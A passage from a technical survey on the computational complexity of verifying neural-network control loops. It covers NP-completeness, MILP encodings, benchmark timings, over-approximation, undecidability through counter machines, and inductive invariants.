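When T is written in binary, the unrolled network can be exponentially larger than the input, so this argument no longer shows that the problem is in NP (the section on binary horizons gives the bound). When T is written in unary and there is a single starting state, running the loop for T steps settles the question. Bazille and colleagues note that this version is P-complete for piecewise-affine maps, which puts it among the hardest problems in P.

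### Two state variables are enough

The hardness proof for a single step has little bearing on a controller that reads only a few numbers, but over many steps the problem is hard even with few variables. Bazille and colleagues consider continuous piecewise-affine maps, given as a list of polyhedral regions with an affine formula for each, and ask whether some point of one region reaches another region within T steps, with T written in unary. They prove that this problem is NP-complete whenever the number of state variables is fixed at two or more.

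A single step of such a map is easy to analyze, since it takes only one linear program per piece. The difficulty comes entirely from repeating the step, because a map with p pieces has up to pᵀ sequences of pieces over T steps.

Their reduction starts from SUBSET-SUM, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the whole numbers A₁, …, Aₙ add up to a goal B. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the goal 9. The solution is to take 3, skip 5 and take 6. The second state variable stores these choices as digits in base 5, with 4 for "take", 1 for "skip" and a final 1 to mark the end, which gives 0.4141. The first state variable stores the place i in the list and the sum so far, as i/8 + sum/256. (For longer lists and larger goals the denominators are larger.) In each step, the map reads the next digit, removes it, adds the corresponding number to the sum if the digit is 4, and moves on to the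 next place:

| Step | Place in the list | Sum | First variable | Second variable, base 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.4141 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2/8 + 3/256 | 0.0141 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3/8 + 3/256 | 0.0041 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 4/8 + 9/256 | 0.0001 |

Each step is affine on a suitable region, because the two variables' leading digits determine which number to add and which digit to subtract. In the starting region the second variable ranges from 0 to 1, so the region contains all 2ⁿ choices. A state is in the target if its first variable encodes place n + 1 and the sum B. One preliminary step sets the first variable to its starting value, and a cap at B + 1 keeps the sum from overflowing into the digits for the place.

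The starting region also contains points that encode no choice, such as those with a digit 2 or 3. Because the map has to be continuous, its formula must change gradually between "skip" and "take", so a point in between might add a fraction of a number and reach the goal without encoding a valid choice. The 3-SAT reduction has the same problem when its variables are set to ½. Bazille and colleagues trace all the difficulties of their proof to such points, and they use base 5 because it leaves space between the valid encodings. Older constructions for piecewise-affine maps assumed that every point on a trajectory is a valid encoding, which works for a single starting point but not for a region.

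The result carries over to neural controllers. A continuous piecewise-affine map on the unit square equals a maximum of minimums of its affine formulas, with at most one minimum per piece, and ReLUs can compute maximums and minimums. A controller of polynomial size can therefore compute the map, and the plant only has to return its control input. The controller grows with the list of numbers, because each number adds several pieces to the map, but the state has only two variables, fewer than in almost any real control problem.

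Bazille and colleagues also prove that their control problem, which asks whether every starting point reaches the target within T steps, is coNP-complete, again with two or more state variables. A certificate for a "no" answer lists the sequence of pieces along one run that misses the target and, for each step, one target inequality that the run violates.

### Chaining the constraints over the steps

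In practice, Akintunde and colleagues answer these questions by writing the unrolled loop as a mixed-integer linear program. The previous section gave an encoding of one ReLU with an auxiliary variable t and a large constant M. Eliminating t and replacing M with separate bounds on the incoming sum gives a tighter version. If the sum s always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the constraints on the output y are

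y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ s − l·z, y ≤ u·(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

As before, z = 0 means the ReLU is on and z = 1 means it is off. A ReLU whose sum can't change sign needs no binary variable, because it is always on if l ≥ 0 and always off if u ≤ 0. Researchers call such ReLUs stable and the others unstable.

To chain the constraints, one makes a copy of them for every step and identifies each step's final state with the next step's initial state. For the vehicle over three steps, the program is

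sₖ = vₖ − 10, pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ, vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − ½yₖ, for k = 0, 1, 2,

with the four ReLU constraints linking each yₖ to sₖ and zₖ. The starting set adds p₀ = 0 and 20 ≤ v₀ ≤ 28, and the target adds p₃ ≥ 50 and v₃ ≥ 12. A solver would return a solution such as v₀ = 28 together with every later position, speed and braking action, so an engineer gets a complete unsafe run to study. If the solver proves that there is no solution, then no permitted start leads to the target after three steps.

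### Solving times in 2018

Akintunde and colleagues built a tool called NSVerify on this encoding and tested it on a pendulum that a trained controller has to keep upright. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the controller chooses a torque, and one step lasts a twentieth of a second. The pendulum's motion involves sines, so they replaced the nonlinear parts of the plant with additional ReLU networks trained to approximate them. Each step added about 246 binary variables and 1,214 constraints to the encoding.

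In the main experiment, the pendulum starts upright or leaning slightly to the right, and may be moving further to the right. The question is whether its angle can still be at least ε after n steps. Akintunde and colleagues tried four values of ε and reported the time that the commercial solver Gurobi needed on a desktop computer:

| Steps | Binary variables | Time for ε = π/200 | Range over all four values of ε |
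|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| 2 | 492 | 0.16 s | 0.16–0.26 s |
| 4 | 984 | 1.69 s | 1.46–2.17 s |
| 6 | 1,476 | 17.06 s | 16.91–20.29 s |
| 8 | 1,968 | 149.81 s | 77.42–149.81 s |

The program grows linearly with the horizon, but the solving time roughly triples with each added step. Eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of motion. If the time continued to triple, 20 steps would take the same computer about two and a half years. The solver is still far faster than trying every pattern, since there could be 2¹⁹⁶⁸ of them at eight steps.

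The tool also found a weakness in the controller. In a one-step test with the pendulum leaning and moving to the left, the controller could let the pendulum speed up beyond a set limit. The tool found no such case in the mirror-image test on the right. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that biased training data may be the cause.

The solver's verdicts apply to the imitation of the pendulum, and the imitation's errors matter more as the horizon grows. The paper's definition allows the imitation error to be measured as an average over sample points, which doesn't limit the error at any particular state. A "no" from the solver therefore proves something about the real pendulum only if the imitation has a guaranteed error bound and the constraints account for it. The solver's rounding could also cause errors, though Akintunde and colleagues report no trouble from it.

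In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019), Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues extended the method to recurrent controllers by turning them into feedforward networks with one layer per past observation. They compared two ways to do this. One multiplies all the observations by the input weights in the first layer, and the other passes each observation along unchanged until the layer that needs it.

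For a controller with 16 hidden units and eight steps of the pendulum, the two constructions produce 11,130 and 4,970 variables. Gurobi took between 240 and 693 seconds with the first and about 0.7 seconds with the second. The variable counts grow with the cube of the horizon, because the encoding at each step contains a fresh copy of the controller's whole history. Carrying the hidden state from step to step as part of the loop's state avoids this, and T copies are then enough. Reachability with T in unary is therefore NP-complete for recurrent ReLU controllers too.

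### Exact reachable sets in 2026

Some newer methods compute the set of all reachable states, which one can then compare with any number of targets. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes this set exactly for loops in which both the controller and the plant are recurrent ReLU networks.

A zonotope is the set of all points reached from a center by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. A hybrid zonotope has additional vectors whose multipliers must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations may link the multipliers. Each choice of values for the two-valued multipliers gives one convex piece, which may be empty, so a hybrid zonotope with b of these multipliers is a union of up to 2ᵇ convex pieces. It can therefore represent the nonconvex sets that ReLUs produce.

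Zhang and Xu pass such a set through the loop layer by layer, without building the unrolled network. The set's description still grows with the horizon, because every unstable ReLU adds one two-valued multiplier, four continuous ones and three equations, all of which remain at later steps.

The paper's main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. A network with four hidden units models the plant, and one with eight serves as the controller. Counting the initial state as step 1, the number of two-valued multipliers is 3 at step 2, 5 at step 3, 6 at step 4 and 9 at step 5. The maximum number of convex pieces therefore rises from 8 at step 2 to 512 at step 5. Checking the sets against an unsafe region takes one mixed-integer program per step.

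These numbers are much smaller than the worst case. Between steps 1 and 5 the loop evaluates its 12 hidden units four times, so there could be up to 48 unstable ReLUs and 2⁴⁸ pieces. Most of the ReLUs are stable because the starting set is small and a fast bounding method called CROWN gives tight bounds on their inputs. A larger starting set or a longer horizon would make more of them unstable.

### Over-approximation

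To avoid this growth, most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach that state.

For a ReLU, the usual over-approximation comes from letting z in the constraints above take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating z then leaves

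y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides form the true graph of the ReLU. Relaxing every ReLU in this way turns the mixed-integer program into a linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time even over many steps. But the linear program also allows runs in which a ReLU's input and output give a point strictly inside the triangle, which a real ReLU cannot produce.

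Zhang and Xu let the user choose how many ReLUs to keep exact. Their method ranks the unstable ReLUs by the area of the triangle, which is −l·u/2, keeps those with the largest areas exact and relaxes the rest. In the two-cart example, keeping at most two ReLUs exact reduces the number of two-valued multipliers at step 5 from nine to two and the maximum number of convex pieces from 512 to 4. Relaxation also enlarges the computed sets. Their plots show the exact sets lying strictly inside the relaxed ones, but they report neither the areas of these sets nor solving times.

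A calculation for the vehicle shows how such a loss can build up. Suppose it starts at between 20 and 24 m/s, which is safe. The simplest over-approximation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity:

| Step | Exact speed range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 24 | 20 to 24 |
| 1 | 15 to 17 | 13 to 19 |
| 2 | 12.5 to 13.5 | 8.5 to 17.5 |
| 3 | 11.25 to 11.75 | 4.75 to 17.5 |

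The exact range of speeds halves at every step, while the computed interval widens. In the first step, the controller reduces the speed by 5 to 7 m/s. Interval arithmetic combines the highest speed, 24 m/s, with the smallest reduction, 5 m/s, although the controller brakes that weakly only at 20 m/s. At step 3, the intervals allow any position from 41.5 to 60.5 metres and any speed up to 17.5 m/s. These ranges include unsafe states, so the method can't confirm that the vehicle is safe. The wide intervals also make the ReLU look unstable from step 2 on, although it is always on.

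Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, identify this kind of lost connection as the main reason why early combinations of network bounds and plant analysis performed poorly. They divide the tools into range methods and functional methods. Range methods compute a set of possible states at each step and keep little information about how those states depend on the initial state. Functional methods keep an approximate formula for the current state in terms of the initial state. The paper's own tool, POLAR-Express, uses a polynomial plus an error interval as the formula. In the vehicle example, the formula v₁ = ½v₀ + 5 gives the exact range of 15 to 17 m/s. According to Wang and colleagues, functional methods handle large starting sets and long horizons better, but calculating with polynomials in many variables takes a lot of computation.

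Over-approximation lets tools handle much longer horizons than the pendulum's eight steps. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a collision avoidance system for drones that chooses among five turning commands once per second. The controller consists of 45 networks, and the previous command helps determine which one runs next. An encounter lasts at most about 20 seconds, so the natural horizon is 20 steps, with up to 5²⁰ (about 10¹⁴) command sequences. The method also covers the aircraft's motion between commands, so it can't miss a collision between two steps.

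The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for neural-network control systems on shared benchmarks. In 2026, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools took part with 12 benchmarks, and all four rely on over-approximation. In the cruise control benchmark, a car has to keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes. Its controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds, so the horizon is 50 steps. If all the neurons were unstable ReLUs, an exact encoding would need 5,000 binary variables for the controller alone. Another benchmark requires a small vehicle to reach a goal region within 10 seconds. With 500 hidden neurons and 50 steps, the same count gives 25,000. (Over-approximation can prove this kind of requirement too, because if the whole computed set lies inside the goal region, every start gets there.)

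Some tools ran up to ten times faster than the year before, according to the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024). For an exact method whose solving time triples with every step, a tenfold speedup would extend the horizon by only two steps.

Unless P equals NP, no improvement of this kind can remove the inconclusive answers altogether, because a polynomial-time method that confirmed every safe loop and no unsafe one would solve a coNP-complete problem. Some tools refine their answers when the first attempt fails. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools of 2026, splits the set of starting states into smaller parts and analyzes them in parallel, partly on graphics processors. For the vehicle, dividing the range from 20 to 24 m/s into 28 equal parts lets plain interval arithmetic prove safety over three steps. With four uncertain state variables, dividing each range into 28 parts would produce 614,656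 boxes.

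## No limit on the number of steps

Reachability with no horizon covers every step, including those after a fixed-horizon check would end. Akintunde and colleagues proved no complexity bound for it, but Schilling and Zimmermann show that it is undecidable, even with a single starting state, a plant that returns its control input as the new state, and a controller with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights. Their proof translates computer programs into controllers, so that the loop of controller and plant reaches its target exactly when the program stops.

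### Two-counter machines

The programs run on a two-counter machine, an extremely simple model of a computer. It has two counters, c₀ and c₁, which can hold whole numbers of any size from 0 upwards, and a program counter, pc, which holds the number of the line to execute next. All three start at 0. There are four instructions:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and moves on to the next line.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0, and moves on to the next line.
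- JZ(i, ℓ), short for "jump if zero", goes to line ℓ if counter i is 0 and otherwise to the next line.
- STOP ends the run. It appears only on the last line.

Here is a program with six lines:

0: INC(0)  1: INC(0)  2: DEC(0)  3: JZ(0, 5)  4: JZ(1, 2)  5: STOP

It raises c₀ to 2 and then counts back down to 0. Because c₁ is always 0, line 4 always jumps back to line 2.

Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these simple machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. The contents of a computer's memory, read as one long string of binary digits, form a whole number, so a few counters can hold them. Two counters can replace several, because one counter can store the numbers a, b and c as the single number 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles this number in a loop, using the second counter as scratch space. This is extremely slow, but speed doesn't affect whether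 a program ever stops.

No algorithm can answer that question for every program. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for his own model of a computer. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own text and then does the opposite of the algorithm's answer, so the answer would be wrong. Minsky's result extends this to two-counter machines.

### A controller that executes a program

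Schilling and Zimmermann use the triple (pc, c₀, c₁) as the state of the loop and build a controller that maps each triple to the next one. The controller contains one gadget for every line except STOP. All the gadgets receive the whole state and work in parallel. The gadget for the current line carries out its instruction, and every other gadget returns the state unchanged.

Each gadget therefore needs a signal that is 1 if pc equals its own line number ℓ and 0 otherwise. The weights in Schilling (2023), *Reachability for neural-network control systems*, the slides of a talk about the proof, give the following detector:

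h = ReLU(pc − ℓ + 1), a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1)).

For line 3, program counter (pc) values of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a = 0, 1, 0 and 0, respectively. The run starts at (0, 0, 0) and integer weights turn whole numbers into whole numbers, so pc never takes a fractional value such as 2.5, at which the detector would output ½. The fractional inputs that complicated the reductions from 3-SAT and SUBSET-SUM therefore don't occur here.

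With the signal a, each instruction takes only a few neurons:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New program counter | New value of c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | pc + a | c₀ + a |
| DEC(0) | pc + a | ReLU(c₀ − a) |
| JZ(0, ℓ′) | pc + a + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)·z | c₀ |

In the last row, z = ReLU(ReLU(1 − c₀) + a − 1). z equals 1 only if the line is active and c₀ is 0, and then the new program counter is ℓ + 1 + ℓ′ − ℓ − 1 = ℓ′. If a is 0, all three gadgets leave the state unchanged. The gadgets for c₁ work the same way.

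The controller then adds up the outputs of all the gadgets. A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, of which k − 2 have merely copied the state, so the last layer subtracts the state k − 2 times. For the six-line program it adds five outputs and subtracts four copies:

| Step | State (pc, c₀, c₁) | Active line | Sum of the five gadgets | Four copies of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0: INC(0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
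| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1: INC(0) | (6, 6, 0) | (4, 4, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0) | 2: DEC(0) | (11, 9, 0) | (8, 8, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0) | 3: JZ(0, 5) | (16, 5, 0) | (12, 4, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 1, 0) | 4: JZ(1, 2) | (18, 5, 0) | (16, 4, 0) |
| 5 | (2, 1, 0) | 2: DEC(0) | (11, 4, 0) | (8, 4, 0) |
| 6 | (3, 0, 0) | 3: JZ(0, 5) | (17, 0, 0) | (12, 0, 0) |
| 7 | (5, 0, 0) | none | (25, 0, 0) | (20, 0, 0) |

In each row, the difference between the last two columns is the state in the next row. After seven steps the program counter is 5, the number of the STOP line. No gadget is active from then on, so the state stops changing. The target is the set of states with pc = 5. If line 2 were INC(0) instead, c₀ would never return to 0, and the loop would never reach the target.

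An algorithm for the reachability problem would thus decide whether any given two-counter program stops, which is impossible. Such an algorithm would also settle many questions unrelated to control. For example, a program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. The corresponding loop reaches its target if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

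The number of layers is the same for every program. The detectors take three layers, the instruction gadgets take three more, and the output layer does the subtraction. Only the width grows, and the first hidden layer has k + 1 neurons for a program with k lines. The whole controller can even stay fixed, because a universal two-counter program can read another program from the starting value of a counter and execute it. The problem is then undecidable for one particular controller and plant, with only the starting state varying.

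### One hidden layer instead of six

Reachability remains undecidable even when the controller has a single hidden layer. Schilling and Zimmermann show this by placing the layers of the original network side by side in one wide layer, as seven parallel tracks. Each track computes one of the original layers and stores its output in the state, where the following track reads it at the next time step. The last track feeds back into the first. One step of the old loop takes seven steps of the new loop, so the six-line program now takes 49 steps.

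The other tracks are also computing, on values that don't belong to any configuration of the machine, and one of them might produce the number of the STOP line by accident. To keep this from counting as reaching the target, the state includes seven extra coordinates that start as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The 1 moves one place per step and returns to the first place every seventh step. The new target requires pc to equal the number of the STOP line and the 1 to be in the first place. The number of state variables in this construction grows with the program, whereas the deep controller always needs three.

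### Earlier undecidability results

Results of this kind are older than the verification of neural networks. Schilling and Zimmermann trace them back to Cristopher Moore, who showed in 1990 that questions about repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map of the plane, such as whether a run is periodic, can be undecidable. In 1991 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. These networks use a ReLU capped at 1 as their activation function, so all values stay between 0 and 1. The network stores the machine's tape in the digits of such a value, which needs more digits as the tape fills up.

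Seen as maps, these networks have many variables, but Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon showed in *Computability with Low-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (1994) that piecewise-linear maps with only two variables can also carry out any computation. In 1996, Heikki Hyötyniemi encoded counter machines in recurrent networks with ordinary ReLUs. Schilling and Zimmermann's 2024 proof is closest to his, and they describe the value of their encoding as mainly pedagogical. They add a version for the control loop, with a separate plant and explicit limits on depth and on the number of state variables.

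Reachability can be undecidable even when values stay within a bounded range, as a real plant's positions and speeds do, instead of growing without limit like the counters. Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding already shows this for exact numbers, and Bournez and colleagues prove undecidability for networks only four neurons wide whose states stay between 0 and 1. (These results do not cover numbers with a limited number of digits, which a later section discusses.) Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved in 2023 that reachability is also undecidable for controllers that are decision trees, whose tests compare one variable with a constant.

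### Why no horizon is long enough

If the loop reaches the target after k steps, k activation patterns prove it, as with a fixed horizon. The difficulty is with loops that never reach the target. With a horizon of T, an algorithm can try every sequence of up to T patterns and answer no if none works. Without a horizon, it would need some other limit on the length of the sequences.

No algorithm can compute, for every loop, a number B, however large, such that the loop reaches its target within B steps if it ever does. Such an algorithm would solve the reachability problem, which is undecidable, because one could compute B and check all runs of up to B steps. For the same reason, no algorithm can produce a finite list of activation patterns that is always sufficient, since the length of the longest sequence in the list would serve as B.

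For programs of a given length that stop, there is a limit on the number of steps. Each of the first five lines of a six-line program has 16 possible instructions (two forms of INC, two of DEC and twelve of JZ), so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 programs of this length. Because the number of programs with k lines is finite for every k, there is a largest number of steps, S(k), that any stopping program with k lines takes. But no computable function of k stays above S(k) for all k. S therefore eventually exceeds 2ᵏ, 2 to the power 2ᵏ, and every other formula that a computer can evaluate, so an exponentially long horizon is not a good enough substitute for an unlimited one.

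### Every unsafe loop can be found

If the target is reachable, an algorithm can still confirm it. For a single starting state, the algorithm simulates the control loop until it reaches the target. For a region of starting states, it checks whether some start reaches the target after k steps, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first yes. If the target is unreachable, neither procedure stops. The procedure for regions works whenever each check is decidable. This holds for linear and piecewise-affine plants because each check is the fixed-horizon problem of the previous section.

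Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a broader class of plants using Büchi automata, machines with finitely many states that read infinitely long strings of symbols. Such an automaton accepts a string if its run passes through marked states infinitely often. A real number can be written as an infinite string with a sign, binary digits and a point. To read several numbers at once, the automaton takes one digit from each at every step, with the points aligned.

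An automaton for y = max(0, x), for example, first reads the signs of x and y. If x is positive, it compares x and y digit by digit and rejects them if they differ. If x is negative, it checks that every digit of y is 0. A few more states handle numbers with two binary expansions, such as 1/2, which is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…. Marco Sälzer and colleagues showed in 2022 that every ReLU network has an automaton of this kind, which accepts exactly those strings in which the output numbers are what the network computes from the input numbers.

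Schilling and Zimmermann consider all plants for which such an automaton exists. They connect the controller's automaton to the plant's to get an automaton for one time step, then connect k copies of it to get one for k steps. They restrict its first numbers to the starting region and its last numbers to the target. The resulting automaton accepts some string exactly if the target is reachable after k steps. Bollig notes that testing whether a Büchi automaton accepts anything takes time linear in the number of its states and transitions. The automata can become very large as k grows, but the proof does not require the method to be efficient.

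The class includes plants that switch between several linear modes, provided that the conditions for choosing the next mode are linear and exactly one of them always holds. It also allows starting regions and targets that are not polyhedra, such as the set of all whole numbers. Reachability is semi-decidable for plants in this class. This matches the lower bound, since the class includes the plant that returns its control input.

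The search eventually exposes every unsafe loop, though nobody can say in advance how long this takes. On a safe loop the search runs forever, and no other method can verify every safe loop. Suppose a verification method produces a computer-checkable proof for each safe loop it can handle. One could then check all possible proofs in order of length. If the method covered every safe loop, this search would make safety semi-decidable, which is impossible when reachability is semi-decidable but undecidable. So every such method misses some safe loops. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them as special cases would produce a method that covers every safe loop.

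### Inductive invariants

Engineers still prove that particular controllers are safe for unlimited time, usually with an inductive invariant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023) explain in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that this is a set of states meeting three conditions: it contains every permitted start, one step from any state in it leads to a state in it, and it contains no unsafe state. A run that starts in the set therefore never leaves it or reaches an unsafe state.

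The vehicle approaching a bend has such an invariant if it starts at 20 to 24 m/s. It consists of four pieces:

| Piece | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | One step leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 to 24 | B |
| B | 20 to 24 | 15 to 17 | C |
| C | 35 to 41 | 12.5 to 13.5 | D |
| D | any | 10 to 11.75 | D |

In every state in A, B and C, the vehicle is still short of the 50-metre mark, and in every state in D its speed is below 12 m/s, so it is safe forever. Piece D ignores the vehicle's position, which keeps increasing and would make Akintunde and colleagues' step-by-step procedure run forever.

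The set of all safe states usually isn't an inductive invariant. A vehicle at 40 metres and 20 m/s is in a safe state, but one step later it is at 60 metres and 15 m/s, which is unsafe. The vehicle never reaches the first of these states from a permitted start, and the invariant has to exclude it.

Checking a proposed invariant is much easier than solving the original problem. The second condition fails exactly if a single step can lead from inside the set to outside it, which is a one-step reachability problem. If the set is a finite union of polyhedra and the plant is piecewise affine, checking the invariant is therefore in coNP, even though the invariant covers infinitely many steps. Zhou and Tripakis find that general-purpose solvers are still slow at this check. In their experiments, using such a solver directly timed out after an hour for every controller larger than two layers of 56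 neurons. Their algorithm instead uses a network verifier to bound the controller's output on part of the invariant, and a second solver to check the plant's response to that output. If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits that part of the invariant into smaller ones. It took seconds for controllers with up to two layers of 1,024 neurons, though in principle the splitting could go on forever.

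### Finding an invariant automatically

Finding the invariant is harder. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, present what they describe as the first automated method for neural controllers. It over-approximates the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when a new set lies within the earlier ones. The union of all the sets is then closed under the loop, and if it contains no unsafe state, it is an inductive invariant.

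The method describes each set by polyhedra whose faces can point only in a fixed list of directions, called a template. For each direction, a mixed-integer linear program computes how far the set extends. Whether the method succeeds depends on the template. In one example, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s. Rectangles bound the two cars' positions separately but not the distance between them, so the sets soon include a collision. Octagons can bound the distance, but they also bound each car's position along the road, so the sets keep moving and never repeat. A custom template that bounds the distance but not the absolute position produces an invariant.

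Bacci and colleagues trained several controllers for each of three tasks and gave the method 300 seconds per controller:

| Task | Controllers proved safe | Average step at which the sets stopped growing | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball (rectangles) | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
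| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

Bacci and colleagues interpret the drop from 20 to 5 as a sign that most of the cruise controllers are no longer safe with small sensor errors. The method can't establish this. When its sets touch an unsafe state, the answer is inconclusive, because the sets may be too large. They also point out that the procedure may never stop.

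A more recent method, from Song, Wang and Yang (2026) in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, trains a second, invertible network to distort the state space so that a box-shaped template appears to be an invariant set in the new coordinates. A verifier then has to prove that one step of the loop maps the box into itself. In the original coordinates the box is a curved region, which can fit the loop's behavior much better than a polyhedron with few faces. The method found an invariant set for each of 45 test systems, while a baseline adapted from earlier work found none. Such a set guarantees safety only for runs that start inside it, and only if it contains no unsafe states. Finding some invariant set is therefore easier than finding one that covers a given starting region.

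People can also supply the invariant themselves. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a theorem prover to show that a car stays safe forever as long as every action satisfies a certain condition. The remaining step is to check that the network's actions satisfy this condition for all states in the invariant, which involves no loop. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, recommends this kind of proof over step-by-step reachability tools, whose approximation errors add up until no conclusion about unlimited time is possible.

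Designers can also change the controller. Song and colleagues mention a method that trains the controller together with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that decreases along every run and so provides an invariant set. If no proof emerges, the designer can keep training or start again with another controller. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the designer needs a proof for only one controller and doesn't have to settle the question for the others.

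### Safe loops without a usable invariant

An inductive invariant is enough to prove safety, and in a sense every safe loop has one, since the set of all reachable states meets the three conditions. But a verifier needs a set that it can write down and check, and the set of reachable states may not be one. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example, a loop that rotates the plane by an irrational fraction of a full turn. The matrix with rows (3/5, −4/5) and (4/5, 3/5) is one such rotation.

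Starting from (1, 0), the state always stays on the circle of radius 1, so it never reaches the region x₁ ≥ 2. Yet no finite union of polyhedra proves this. A polygon around the circle has only finitely many corners at the greatest distance from the center, and the rotation carries each of them to infinitely many points, so some of those points lie outside the polygon. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that the only invariant made of finitely many polyhedra is the whole plane, which contains the unsafe region. With quadratic inequalities the proof is easy, because they can describe the circle, which is an invariant.

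An algorithm can determine whether a polyhedral invariant exists for a single linear map. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for programs that may apply two linear maps in any order, if the invariant can be any finite union of polyhedra. The case of a single convex polyhedron per program line remained open until *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) showed that it is undecidable too. This result holds even for deterministic programs with six numerical variables, which closely resemble loops with a multi-mode plant.

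Monniaux's proof also uses counter machines, but in his construction the program is safe whether or not the machine stops. Alongside the counters, the program tracks the number of steps t and the sum 1 + 2 + … + t, so these pairs lie on a parabola. If the machine stops, the run visits finitely many states, and a bounded polyhedral invariant exists. If the machine runs forever, a polyhedron that contains all its states must extend to infinity in a straight line. The parabola curves upwards, so this line eventually passes below it, and from points below the parabola the program would reach the bad state. A polyhedral invariant therefore exists if and only if the machine stops.

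Monniaux notes that the search for an invariant is semi-decidable, because one can list all candidates and check each one. An engineer could run this search alongside the search for an unsafe run. The combined search stops for every unsafe loop and for every safe loop that has an invariant in the chosen format. For the rotation and the region x₁ ≥ 2, the search runs forever if the format allows only polyhedra, but stops if the format also allows quadratic inequalities. Any richer format with checkable invariants still has no invariant for some other safe loops.

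## A horizon written in binary

A finite horizon T makes reachability decidable again, because an algorithm can unroll the loop. But when T is written in binary, the unrolled network can be exponentially larger than the input. Bazille and colleagues left the complexity of this case open in 2016. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez et al., November 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for ReLU networks.

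Their loop applies a network N over and over to a state with four coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The network has width 4, meaning that no hidden layer has more than four neurons, though it may have many layers. For such networks, reachability is NP-complete when T is in unary, NEXP-complete when T is in binary, and undecidable when there is no bound. The previous two sections gave similar results for the first and third cases with other networks. Here all three come from one construction, in which the loop carries out the steps of a Turing machine. (A later section covers the extension to smooth activations, which needs width 6.)

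### Why counters are too slow

The loop that Schilling and Zimmermann built to execute two-counter programs cannot be the basis of this proof. A counter changes by at most 1 per step, so one that starts at 0 is at most T after T steps and has no more digits than T. An algorithm can therefore follow the whole run in polynomial memory by storing the line number, the two counters and the number of steps so far. Letting the counters start at any whole number changes little, because a counter that starts above T cannot reach 0 within T steps, so its exact value doesn't matter. For these loops, deciding whether the program stops within T steps is therefore in PSPACE, and it could be NEXP-hard only if PSPACE equalled NEXP.

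The limitation also shows in how slowly counters handle a long tape. A counter can hold a tape of 1,000 binary symbols as a number of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To read one symbol and move on, the program has to halve this number, which takes about 2⁹⁹⁹ rounds if it can only add and subtract 1. An exponentially long tape would need doubly exponentially many steps, more than a binary T of polynomial length can express.

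### A tape stored as one number

A Turing machine works on a tape divided into cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. The machine has a head over one cell and is in one of finitely many states. In each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. This symbol and the current state determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters, and whether the head moves left or right.

Bournez and colleagues store a tape as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is

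3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

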